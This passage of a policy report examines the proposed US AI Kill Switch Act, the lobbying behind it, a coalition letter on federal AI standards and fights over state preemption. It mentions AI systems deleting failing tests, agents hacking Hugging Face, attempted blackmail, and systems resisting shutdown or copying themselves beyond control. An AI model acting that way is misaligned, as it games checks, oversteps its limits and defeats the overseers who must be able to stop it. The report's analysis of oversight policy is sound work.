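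Kennedy's version deals with companies that are unable to stop their systems, but not with those that refuse to. A company usually has good reasons to stop a rogue AI, including the risk of lawsuits and embarrassment. But turning off a popular model is very expensive, and executives may persuade themselves that a quick patch will do. Lieu's version lets an official overrule them. The advantage of Kennedy's is that no official can use the switch against a company the president dislikes.

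Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked Kennedy's bill because he thought it too broad. He worried that it would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Lieu and Moran thresholds largely resolve Paul's concern about medical software, since very few medical programs cost $100 million in computing and earn $500 million a year. An official could not order a hospital to shut anything down, though the hospital might lose a service if its supplier had to obey an order.

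### Objections to a shutdown power

The triggers are very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Large developers might see such behavior every day and owe CISA a report each time, and the serious cases could get lost among the trivial ones. Supporters can point out that an order must still be proportionate, so a deleted test should not lead to the shutdown of a model, but this does not reduce the number of reports. Some breadth is worth keeping, because nobody can list every way an AI system might go wrong, and a company would readily argue that its disaster was not on the list. The bill could keep its broad definition for incidents, require a finding of serious danger before any order, and let companies report minor cases in batches.

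Companies will also object that an order stays in force while they contest it. A company that earns $20 billion a year in revenue from a system would lose about $55 million for each day of a shutdown, or nearly $400 million over the week that a petition to the secretary can take. But if a petition suspended the order, the system would keep running through the emergency. The company also doesn't have to wait a week for relief, since nothing in the bill prevents it from immediately asking the D.C. Circuit to suspend the order.

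The lack of an end date is harder to defend. When Chilson attacked the 2024 model bill, Green-Lowe could point to a two-month limit, but an order under H.R. 9917 could last indefinitely. Even the Hawley and Blumenthal testing programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. H.R. 9917 could make shutdown orders lapse after 30 days unless the secretary found that the danger continued, which would place very little burden on the government.

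Political abuse is a more serious worry. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* pointed out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. Thierer considers any government kill switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The clause on suspending accounts supports his concern. Companies must be able to cut off users whom the secretary identifies as likely to break the law or even the company's terms of service. After any covered incident, an order could include such suspensions if they were proportionate to the incident. An official who wanted an excuse could probably find a covered incident at any large developer, so protection against abuse depends mostly on the proportionality requirement and the courts.

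Reason recalls a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared for free speech. Its sponsors argued that it would narrow a vaguer power the president already had under the Communications Act of 1934. Defenders of the AI Kill Switch Act can make much the same argument about export law. Mowshowitz's argument for the 2024 bill also applies here, because a statute at least creates a record and a route to court. But H.R. 9917 would add a new power without removing the improvised ones. A stronger version would limit those powers, require a second official's consent and give the secretary a few days to report to Congress.

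Thierer also raises the First Amendment, though courts have not settled how far it protects what an AI system writes. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, because the government's reasons concerned national security rather than anything users said. A shutdown order would therefore have a good chance in court if officials issued it because a model had escaped control, but a poor chance if they issued it because they disliked a chatbot's answers.

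Shutting down a model may cause other services to fail. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern for businesses that depend on AI, and a failure would be much worse at a power grid or a hospital. The secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on technical capability, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat that duty. It requires an order to be proportionate to the incident and doesn't mention the damage the order itself might do. If a model had caused $100 million in losses, a shutdown that cost its customers $1 billion could still satisfy the wording. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to weigh the harm from the shutdown and by requiring backups for critical services.

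Thierer expects the rules to create a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard and then stopping. He also fears the rules would put American developers at a disadvantage, and compares AI with commercial drones, where he blames years of American paperwork for China's lead. The comparison is weak because the bill requires no approval before a company trains or releases anything. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network instead predicts that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. If Beall is right, though, companies have a strong reason to build the switches without a law.

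American law also cannot shut down a copy of a model running in another country, as Thierer notes. The same is true of model weights that have been stolen or that a developer has published for download. A developer that only publishes weights and runs no hosted service probably falls outside the bill. One that does both must keep the ability to shut down a system whose copies it does not control. The secretary could read the duty as covering only the developer's own servers, which would leave the downloaded copies running. A stricter reading would in effect forbid large companies to publish their most powerful models. Mowshowitz saw the same conflict in the 2024 model bill, since nobody can recall published weights. Congress ought to choose between these readings itself, because either would have large consequences for open models.

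Finally, an AI system might resist being shut down. The bill treats interference with a shutdown instruction as an emergency, but the response it authorises is another instruction to shut down. That could still work if the system runs only on the company's own machines, since people can cut the power without the software's cooperation. It would fail against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. A shutdown power is therefore most useful early, while a system is misbehaving but cannot yet escape, so companies need to notice trouble quickly. H.R. 9917 would be stronger if it required a switch that the AI system could not reach, regular drills to check that the switch works, and monitoring good enough to show when to use it.

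## Winning sponsors, and judging whether a group shaped a bill

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, however well an advocacy group has drafted it. Nearly 10,000 House bills came before H.R. 9917 in a Congress less than 19 months old, and only a few percent of bills become law. Getting a bill introduced is therefore a smaller achievement than a group may claim. The group needs a sponsor who will still be asking colleagues for support six months later, and usually a second sponsor from the other party.

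### The aide who handles technology

Groups win sponsors mostly through meetings, usually with an aide. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff, some of whom work in the district and rarely deal with legislation. The aide who covers technology often covers several other subjects and may decide whether an issue reaches the member.

*On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a LessWrong post by ethanelasky (2026), reports that congressional aides sometimes write a bill or an amendment themselves, and that members rely on them, and on lobbyists and think tanks, for expertise. Many want to learn about AI but don't know whom to trust. The post advises people who work in AI to ask for the technology aide, mention that they live in the district, and bring a memo of between half a page and three pages. It estimates that the whole effort takes several hours. That may be optimistic, since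 the author had just returned from a conference in Washington and was trying to recruit colleagues, but the advice is easy to test.

Some people join the staff instead. The Horizon fellowship, which ethanelasky recommends, helps people with technical backgrounds get government jobs. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices. Critics saw a donor buying influence over legislation. Congress has long accepted fellows paid by outside bodies, including scientific societies, and a fellow works for the member rather than the donor. Even so, a fellow who writes the first memo on a subject can influence a bill more than a dozen visiting lobbyists can, and that influence won't appear in lobbying reports.

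ControlAI's work centres on briefings. In March 2026 it reported having briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. If each office belonged to a different voting member, that would be about one in six members. But ControlAI counts an office whether it met the member or a junior aide. A separate page on its American work gives a total of more than 100 since mid-2025, described in one place as members and staff briefed and in another as briefings. Those counts can differ because several people can attend the same briefing, and the same person can attend more than one. All of these figures come from ControlAI, which gives no list of offices with them that an outsider could check.

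They also measure effort more than results. The closest thing to a result is ControlAI's report that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign, more than 110 in total. That is impressive for a group that began by cold-emailing legislators, many of whom had never heard of the risk. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Signing a statement that superintelligence threatens national security is also much easier than sponsoring a bill. ControlAI gives no equivalent rate for Congress.

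Access to a congressional office often produces no results. An aide may change jobs, forcing the group to start again with a successor. The member may not sit on any of the relevant committees, or the group may explain the danger well but fail to request something a legislator could do that month. An office may also be polite to everyone, and a group can easily mistake that for agreement.

Nonprofits are also at a disadvantage in getting meetings with senior officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local campaign donors. The researchers randomly chose which offices to tell that the visitors were donors. Senior officials made themselves available at least three times as often when the office knew. Charities can't give to candidates, so their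 staff will more often meet junior aides.

### A witness and a future sponsor

Groups also try to get their people invited to testify at hearings. Committee staff choose the witnesses but need suggestions, which a group that has already briefed them can offer. On 25 June 2025, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network (AIPN) testified before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank.

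Beall fitted his warning to the hearing's subject, which was why American AI had to lead. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025), he told members that the United States was in two races. One was a commercial and military race with China, which America should win. The other, towards superintelligence, he called "humanity against time". He urged Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponisation. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he thought the government should consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing.

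Members drew quite different conclusions from this testimony. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, concluded that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats, and asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of a system. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He concluded that America had to win, and asked where it should put its data centres. Describing the danger as a race gets people who care about China to listen, but it also encourages them to push for faster AI development.

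The exchange that matters most for the Kill Switch Act came near the end. The transcript identifies the questioner only as Moran, but Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* gives his full name, Nathaniel Moran, so he is the Texas Republican who later sponsored the Act with Lieu. Moran began by arguing that American innovators would win if the government got out of their way. He then brought up AI systems that do their own research and write their own rules, sometimes in ways "that we can't control". He asked how the United States could use them while keeping them from China, and what red line China must not cross.

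Beall answered a slightly different question. His red line was a system able to build its own successors, whoever owned it, and he said the government had to get involved in testing at that point. Moran replied, "I absolutely agree".

The hearing is good evidence that Moran was thinking about loss of control a year before he put his name to a bill on it, but weak evidence of who prompted his interest. Beall had not mentioned automated AI research in his opening statement, so Moran did not get the subject from that. Aides often write members' questions, and witnesses sometimes suggest some to them, so AIPN may have suggested this one, or Moran may have got the idea from the news. Clark, who answered first, made much the same point, saying that nobody would want an AI to design its successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. The hearing's importance was also limited because the select committee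 had no power to send bills to the House floor.

### Offering words, finding a partner, endorsing

Once an office is interested, a group can give it a complete model bill, a page of definitions, or a few changes to someone else's draft. Small changes can matter a lot. According to ethanelasky, people involved in writing legislation on independent auditors described conditions under which an auditor would have to be a for-profit company, could not hire anyone who had recently left a frontier laboratory, and could not take money from funders with ties to one. Not all of these conditions would exclude every nonprofit, but METR, which investigated the Hugging Face hack, could fail at least one.

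The conditions have a respectable purpose, since an auditor should not depend on the companies it audits. The post argues that they would exclude some of the people who best understand the models, and let a company hide behind a weaker auditor that the government had approved. Groups funded by Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, also have an obvious interest in the outcome. The account rests on private conversations whose participants ethanelasky could not name, so it is better evidence of what drafters were considering than of what any bill contains. An advocate who was not in touch with those offices would not have known about the conditions.

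Bills with sponsors from both parties are harder to dismiss as one side's project, so a group that knows two offices are interested will often put them in touch. Lieu uses the contrast with Moran as a selling point, describing Moran as "a conservative Republican from Texas" and himself as a progressive Democrat. The two didn't need a group to introduce them, because they had served together on the House Judiciary Committee in the previous Congress and were both already working on AI bills.

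Endorsement usually comes last. A few days before introduction, the sponsor's office shows the text to friendly groups and collects a sentence or two from each for the press release. These quotes show other offices that somebody has read the bill and will defend it. An endorsement takes the group little effort and shows only that it liked the text it saw. It looks the same whether the group wrote half of the bill or received it the night before.

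### What lobbying usually changes

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) presents a formal model of lobbying as help for legislators who already have goals but lack the time and staff to pursue them all. A lobbyist supplies research, political intelligence and labour that a legislator can use only on the lobbyist's issue. This model differs from the common views of lobbying as persuasion or as a trade of money for votes.

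Suppose an office has 100 hours a month for legislation and spends 30 on AI and 70 on rural hospitals. A group offers the equivalent of 20 hours of work on AI. The office might now put 25 of its own hours into AI, for a total of 45, and 75 into hospitals. It gets more done on both. An office that doesn't care about AI gains nothing from the offer and turns it down. Hall and Deardorff therefore predict that lobbyists will spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, and that lobbying will affect how hard those legislators work rather than how they vote. They compared these predictions with earlier studies of lobbying and did not run a new test.

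Their model fits AIPN's work with a sympathetic Moran better than ControlAI's approach of writing to everyone. But it assumes that legislators know what they want. In 2025 many had no view on superintelligence, so a briefing could turn an uncommitted legislator into an ally. Experiments give only limited support to this idea. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures that randomised which legislators were lobbied and found no detectable effect. Members of Congress hearing about extinction for the first time may respond differently from state legislators dealing with ordinary bills, but it would be unwise to count on that.

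Even strong support rarely moves policy quickly. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington for four years, drawing on interviews with more than 300 people. Policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues by the end, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot. Money explained little about who won, partly because rich and poor groups were often on the same side. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage because they only needed to prevent change.

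A group can therefore work well for four years without visible results, and when a law does pass, there has often been a larger change than lobbying alone, such as a shift in control of Congress or in public attention. John Kingdon described how such shifts work in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 23 case studies and 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. He found that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. A disaster or an election occasionally brings them together and briefly opens what he called a policy window. The people who benefit have usually been promoting their proposal for years and attach it to whatever problem has just appeared.

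That makes influence difficult to see. The group's real work was done years earlier, while the public record is full of the disaster.

### Testing a claim of influence

The best evidence that a group shaped a bill is the bill's text. *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used a computer to compare nearly a million state bills with model bills from outside groups. It found that more than 10,000 bills over eight years were almost entirely copies, and that more than 2,100 of those became law. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) used two datasets of model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that brings together companies and state legislators. It found that legislators relied on these bills most when they were short of time and staff and sympathetic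 to business. Both results fit the subsidy model.

Members of Congress also copy outside groups' wording into bills, even though Congress is better staffed than state legislatures. *Banks' Lobbyists Help in Drafting Financial Bills* (Lipton and Protess, New York Times, 2013) drew on emails about a House bill on derivatives. Citigroup's suggestions accounted for more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines, and two important paragraphs copied the bank's wording almost exactly. Congress passed the provision the following year as part of a spending bill. Without the emails, outsiders would have known little more than that Citigroup supported the bill.

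Failing to find a group's wording in a bill is weaker evidence that the group had no influence in Congress than in a state legislature. The House has its own drafting lawyers, the Office of the Legislative Counsel, who put members' requests into statutory language, so a group's idea can survive even if its wording doesn't. A group whose bill dies in committee may also find its clauses in a later law. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) used software to match sections of the 2010 health-care law with earlier bills, most of which had not advanced.

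The next step is to check dates, because a bill can draw on a proposal or respond to an event only if it was written afterwards. Final texts seldom help establish the order, but drafts and leftover time stamps do.

Sponsors like to present a bill as their own idea, and advocacy groups like to claim credit for it when talking to donors. Statements against the speaker's interest therefore deserve more weight, such as a sponsor thanking a group for drafting a clause, or a group admitting that it first saw the bill on the day it was introduced.

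Lobbying reports are most specific once a bill has a number, but the most influential work happens earlier. For a bill introduced in July, the relevant report covers April to June and may describe the lobbying only as "artificial intelligence policy".

An observer can also compare the bill with what the group asked for. A general resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Three months after Beall asked for a programme to test for loss of control, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to create one, but Clark had asked the same committee for federal testing, and many others wanted it too. A shared unusual detail, such as an odd definition or a number that nobody else would have chosen, is better evidence.

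The hardest question is what would have happened without the group. The sponsor's earlier record helps answer it, because a legislator who had worked on the subject for years may have needed no persuading. A comparison with similar members whom the group never met also helps, if those members can be identified. It also helps to judge each stage separately, because a group might have had no effect on whether a bill appeared, some effect on its definitions, and a large effect on how many colleagues cosponsored it.

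### The record on the Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is a useful test because the sponsors posted a draft that still had its time stamp.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues the export directive that takes two Anthropic models offline |
| Late June | Moran introduces the AI Incident Reporting Act |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
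| 13 July, 1:07 p.m. | Time stamp on the posted draft of the Kill Switch Act |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the bill, with endorsements from five groups |

Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* describes most of this sequence, but its headline is wrong. The sponsors had a draft before the breach became public, but they introduced the bill a week after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

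The draft's time stamp is earlier than the first public report of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI itself did not know of its agents' part for another week. The bill therefore can't have been a reaction to that incident, although Reason reported concerns that it was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The draft's footer, in the copy from the U.S. House of Representatives, also ends in the number 13. If that counts saved versions, as seems likely, drafting had been under way for some time. The bill might still be hasty, since the draft came only 31 days after the export directive, and Reason's complaint about unintended consequences does not depend on the dates.

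Lieu's own account points to that directive. He says the June episode "proves my point" against those who argue that the government already has the tools it needs, because Washington had to improvise with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a shutdown. The order of events makes his account believable. By 6 August he was stressing the hacks instead, and CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reported that he thought they made passage more urgent. This is close to the pattern Kingdon described, in which a new problem creates demand for an existing proposal.

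Lieu doesn't credit an outside group in either account. The reports by Politico and Nextgov/FCW don't name an outside drafter, and MacKenzie claims no part in the writing when announcing the endorsement by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The file name in the footer has the form that the House's drafting lawyers use, so their office produced the posted text. The file name doesn't show who gave the lawyers their instructions. An aide could have written the instructions alone, worked from a group's memo, or borrowed from older bills.

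The endorsements show that several groups were in contact with the sponsors before the bill appeared. Politico, which saw the text before introduction, reported that AIPN and the Alliance for Secure AI already supported it. The release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu names four of the five endorsers, AIPN, the Alliance, ARI and ControlAI, but gives a job title, "AI and National Security Lead", in place of the fifth. At least one news story, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), repeated the job title as though it were a group. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* correctly names the fifth endorser as the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

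Lobbying reports cannot show who wrote the bill. The first reports that could list H.R. 9917 by number cover July to September and were due on 20 October. A group that lists the bill there lobbied on it at some point in the quarter, most likely after 23 July. But the bill was drafted in June and early July, before it had a number.

The Act's contents do not point strongly to any of the five. ControlAI and FLI want superintelligence prohibited, and the Act does not prohibit it. Beall had told Moran that the danger starts when AI can build its successors, but the Act's covered incidents do not include automated research. Nor does the Act create the classified testing programme he asked for. A group can still help with a bill that omits its favourite idea, and may have asked for more than it got, so the comparison shows at most that the Act does not simply reproduce one group's requests.

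The Act's closest ancestor may be California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of their largest models. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, and would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The Kill Switch Act has close equivalents of all three provisions, and its reporting period matches the one in California's later law. Encode co-sponsored both California bills, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047. Neither group is among the five in Lieu's release.

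If the federal drafters borrowed from California, the advocates with the best claim to having shaped the Act's structure did their work two years earlier, on a bill that failed. The resemblance does not prove this, because New York's legislature also used the $100 million figure, and by 2026 anyone drafting an AI bill would have had these texts to consult. Still, the groups working with a sponsor when a bill is introduced may not be the ones whose ideas are in it.

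Lieu probably did not need the groups to win him over. He has a degree in computer science. In January 2023 he introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written, and that spring he co-sponsored a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. He did both before ARI existed, AIPN began lobbying or ControlAI came to Washington. FLI was older, though its open letter on a pause came two months after Lieu's resolution. Lieu then co-chaired the last Congress's bipartisan AI task force, as Broadband Breakfast notes. He might well have answered the June directive with some sort of shutdown bill even if none of the five groups had existed.

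It is less clear whether AIPN influenced Moran. He took his seat in January 2023 with no comparable record on technology and talked in 2025 mostly about beating China. A year later, he sponsored two bills on AI incidents within a month of each other. Something changed his priorities, and the possible influences include AIPN, Anthropic's testimony, his own staff and visible improvements in the models. AIPN could strengthen its claim by publishing what it sent his office and when, if he did not object.

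Based on this record, the most likely explanation is that Lieu and Moran already wanted such a bill, their aides and the House's lawyers wrote it, and some of the groups commented on drafts and endorsed it. A group may have done much more in private, but anyone who claims that, whether to praise or attack the group, should produce a draft or an email that shows it.

The groups' work since the bill's introduction is easier to see. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page for people phoning their representatives, uses a script that ControlAI contributed. ControlAI refuses to support measures that don't address extinction, so it evidently thinks a shutdown power does, even one that leaves companies free to build superintelligence.

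Others have started pushing too, which will make any later success hard to attribute. In September IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, described OpenAI's plan to lobby for mandatory national safety requirements, and cited a Punchbowl News report that the company had contacted several congressional offices on 9 September. OpenAI wasn't necessarily asking for this bill. But if Congress passes an AI law next year, five nonprofits, the largest AI company, two hacks and a change of party control in the House will all be possible explanations.

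### A bill that ControlAI did write

ControlAI openly says that it drafted a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* states that the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped, and that lawmakers who support the group's campaign will soon introduce the bill. The bill would also monitor and restrict precursors to superintelligence and start Britain negotiating an international agreement.

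ControlAI has said openly that it wrote this bill, so its silence about the American one is slight evidence that it did not write that one. But disclosure is riskier in the United States. British backbenchers get very little official help with drafting, so campaign groups often supply the text of their bills, and this causes little embarrassment. Members of Congress have professional drafters, and a sponsor who admitted to using a lobby group's text would give opponents a line of attack. Critics already accuse the AI safety groups of being fronts for a few donors, which gives the groups and their sponsors another reason for discretion.

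Writing the whole text of a bill does not mean that ControlAI has influenced British law, because a backbench bill seldom passes unless the government supports it or at least lets it through. By March 2026, one of ControlAI's supporters had proposed a smaller measure, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would recognise superintelligent AI as able to "escape human oversight" and threaten national security. An amendment to a government bill has a better chance of becoming law than a free-standing ban, because the government already wants the rest of the bill to pass.

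The draft is also hard to reconcile with what ControlAI tells Americans. Leahy and Alfour object to one country restricting precursors on its own, yet the British bill would do that before any agreement exists. ControlAI could reply that Britain has much less computing power to lose than the United States, and that a smaller country has to offer something if it wants to lead negotiations. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a British minister would want to know why the company should stay.

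## Building a coalition and agreeing on minimum terms

No American group is strong enough to get a federal law passed alone, although ControlAI could draft its British bill with the help of one parliamentary lawyer. If ten groups bring a senator ten different requests, the senator can grant the easiest one and claim to have listened. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals tried to prevent this by writing jointly to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Chuck Schumer, the minority leader. Senators were then negotiating a framework bill, which would set general rules for frontier AI instead of creating a single power such as a shutdown order.

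In the letter published by ARI (2026), the signatories want the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. They want advanced models to undergo mandatory independent evaluation, with more examination before deployment. They also want federal standards to be a floor, because Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They call these terms the minimum they would expect. They say whistleblower protection and safer chatbots for children "deserve Congress's attention", but they do not make them conditions.

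If Congress extended California's approach to the whole country and added outside auditors, it would meet the demand for independent evaluation but not the demand about standards, because each company would still set its own limits.

### Who signed and who did not

| Kind of group | Signatories | Political leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly AI | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project | Nonpartisan |
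| Consumers and technology companies' power | Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project | Left of centre, except Consumer Reports |
| Children and families | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies | The Institute for Family Studies is conservative, the others nonpartisan |
| Elections and government | Common Cause, Issue One | Common Cause leans left, Issue One works with both parties |
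| Economic policy and veterans | Economic Security Project Action, CommonDefense.us | Left of centre |

The leanings are a rough judgement, and Humans in Control is in the top row mainly because of its name. By this count, seven of the 20 organisations lean left and one leans right. That imbalance was a weakness in a letter to a Senate with a Republican majority, especially since many conservatives also want to protect state laws. The Alliance for Secure AI helps a little because its head, Steinhauser, is a Republican strategist.

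The individuals were Alex Bores, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Girish Sastry of Guidelight, and AI researcher Alexander Turner. Bores sponsored New York's frontier AI law in the state assembly and would not want Congress to displace it.

Only three of the five groups that endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act in July signed the letter: the Alliance, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The other two, ControlAI and the AI Policy Network (AIPN), did not. Neither did PauseAI US, Irreplaceable, Humans First or any trade union, and MIRI did not sign as an organisation.

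Groups that didn't sign the letter don't necessarily disagree with it, since the organisers may not have asked everyone. But ControlAI declines to support measures that don't address extinction, and a law could meet all the letter's terms while still allowing companies to build superintelligence. AIPN presents AI safety as a matter of national security, which is mostly a federal responsibility, so it might lose Republican allies and gain little by defending state powers.

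The Kill Switch Act's endorsers, which all work mainly on AI, had a finished text and did not have to agree on who should write general safety standards. The letter's signatories agreed on principles for a bill that nobody had published. Their list is much broader, which helps show senators that concern about frontier AI extends beyond the groups founded to work on it.

### What the signatories give up

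FLI wants superintelligence prohibited and MIRI wants a treaty to stop it, yet FLI and Bourgon both signed a letter that mentions neither a prohibition nor a treaty. The consumer and children's groups accepted that their own issues would come second. They also signed a statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", which some of their supporters will find far-fetched, and some senators might too. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted Congress to pass safety standards by the end of the year but told Reuters that talk of human extinction was "over the top", according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

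Groups that care mainly about catastrophe made a less obvious concession by signing, because they would then find it embarrassing to accept a strong federal law that displaced state laws. They might otherwise have accepted one, since an AI disaster would not stop at a state border.

In return, safety groups get allies with more members and longer experience of fighting technology companies, and the other groups get people who understand the models. The list also makes it harder for a senator to win over one part of the coalition by, for example, adding a clause on children's chatbots. But the signatories did not promise to oppose a bill that met only two of their three demands, which is the sort of bill Congress is most likely to offer them.

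### The fight over state law

State powers are in the letter because Republicans had spent more than a year trying to limit those powers. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, with no federal safety rules in exchange. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was among the first to object. According to techyes' *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*, she and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year version that would have let states keep enforcing laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. The deal collapsed within days, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

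The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because once the deal had failed, the moratorium was going to lose, and even Cruz voted against it. Still, the attempt helped organise the moratorium's opponents. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) quoted a state legislator who thought the threat had brought the two parties closer on technology policy.

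Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn but gave up. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that under the order, a Justice Department team would challenge state AI laws in court, and states whose laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to some federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and funding. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that six Democratic senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced the GUARDRAILS Act in March 2026 to stop the order from taking effect. Lieu was among the sponsors of the House version.

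The White House also pressed states directly. In February it wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, was "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia won a state Senate seat and plans to bring the bill back.

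On 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Blackburn's own draft would set up a national framework but let state attorneys general keep enforcing child protection measures, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill*. By then, supporters of preemption had largely accepted that they would have to offer some federal rules in return.

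### The Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan published the most detailed offer on 4 June 2026, in the 269-page discussion draft of their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bind developers that build the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists their main duties as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, disclosing risk assessments before releasing a model, and hiring licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to the developer's records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

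The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or harmful action by the model without meaningful human oversight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would supervise the system with $300 million over three years.

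In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use the models. The audits, the transparency duties and the main limits on states would then expire unless Congress renewed them.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) collected reactions to the draft, and few people were happy with all of it. Steinhauser liked the audits but wanted the states to keep leading. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen thought the duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft "a hard no". The industry group NetChoice warned that the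 audits could expose trade secrets, and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

It was also unclear which laws would survive. Trahan's office expected the draft to displace a California law on disclosing training data, while the Examiner reported that Illinois's new transparency bill for the largest models would survive. But an Illinois bill about how developers handle risk looks much like regulation of how they build models, so a company would have had a decent argument for ignoring it. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would use such a clause to challenge state laws in court.

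The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, grew out of this draft. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the Kill Switch Act, and it went to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that Hawley and Blumenthal used. As in the June draft, licensed outside organisations would examine developers, and developers would have to report incidents.

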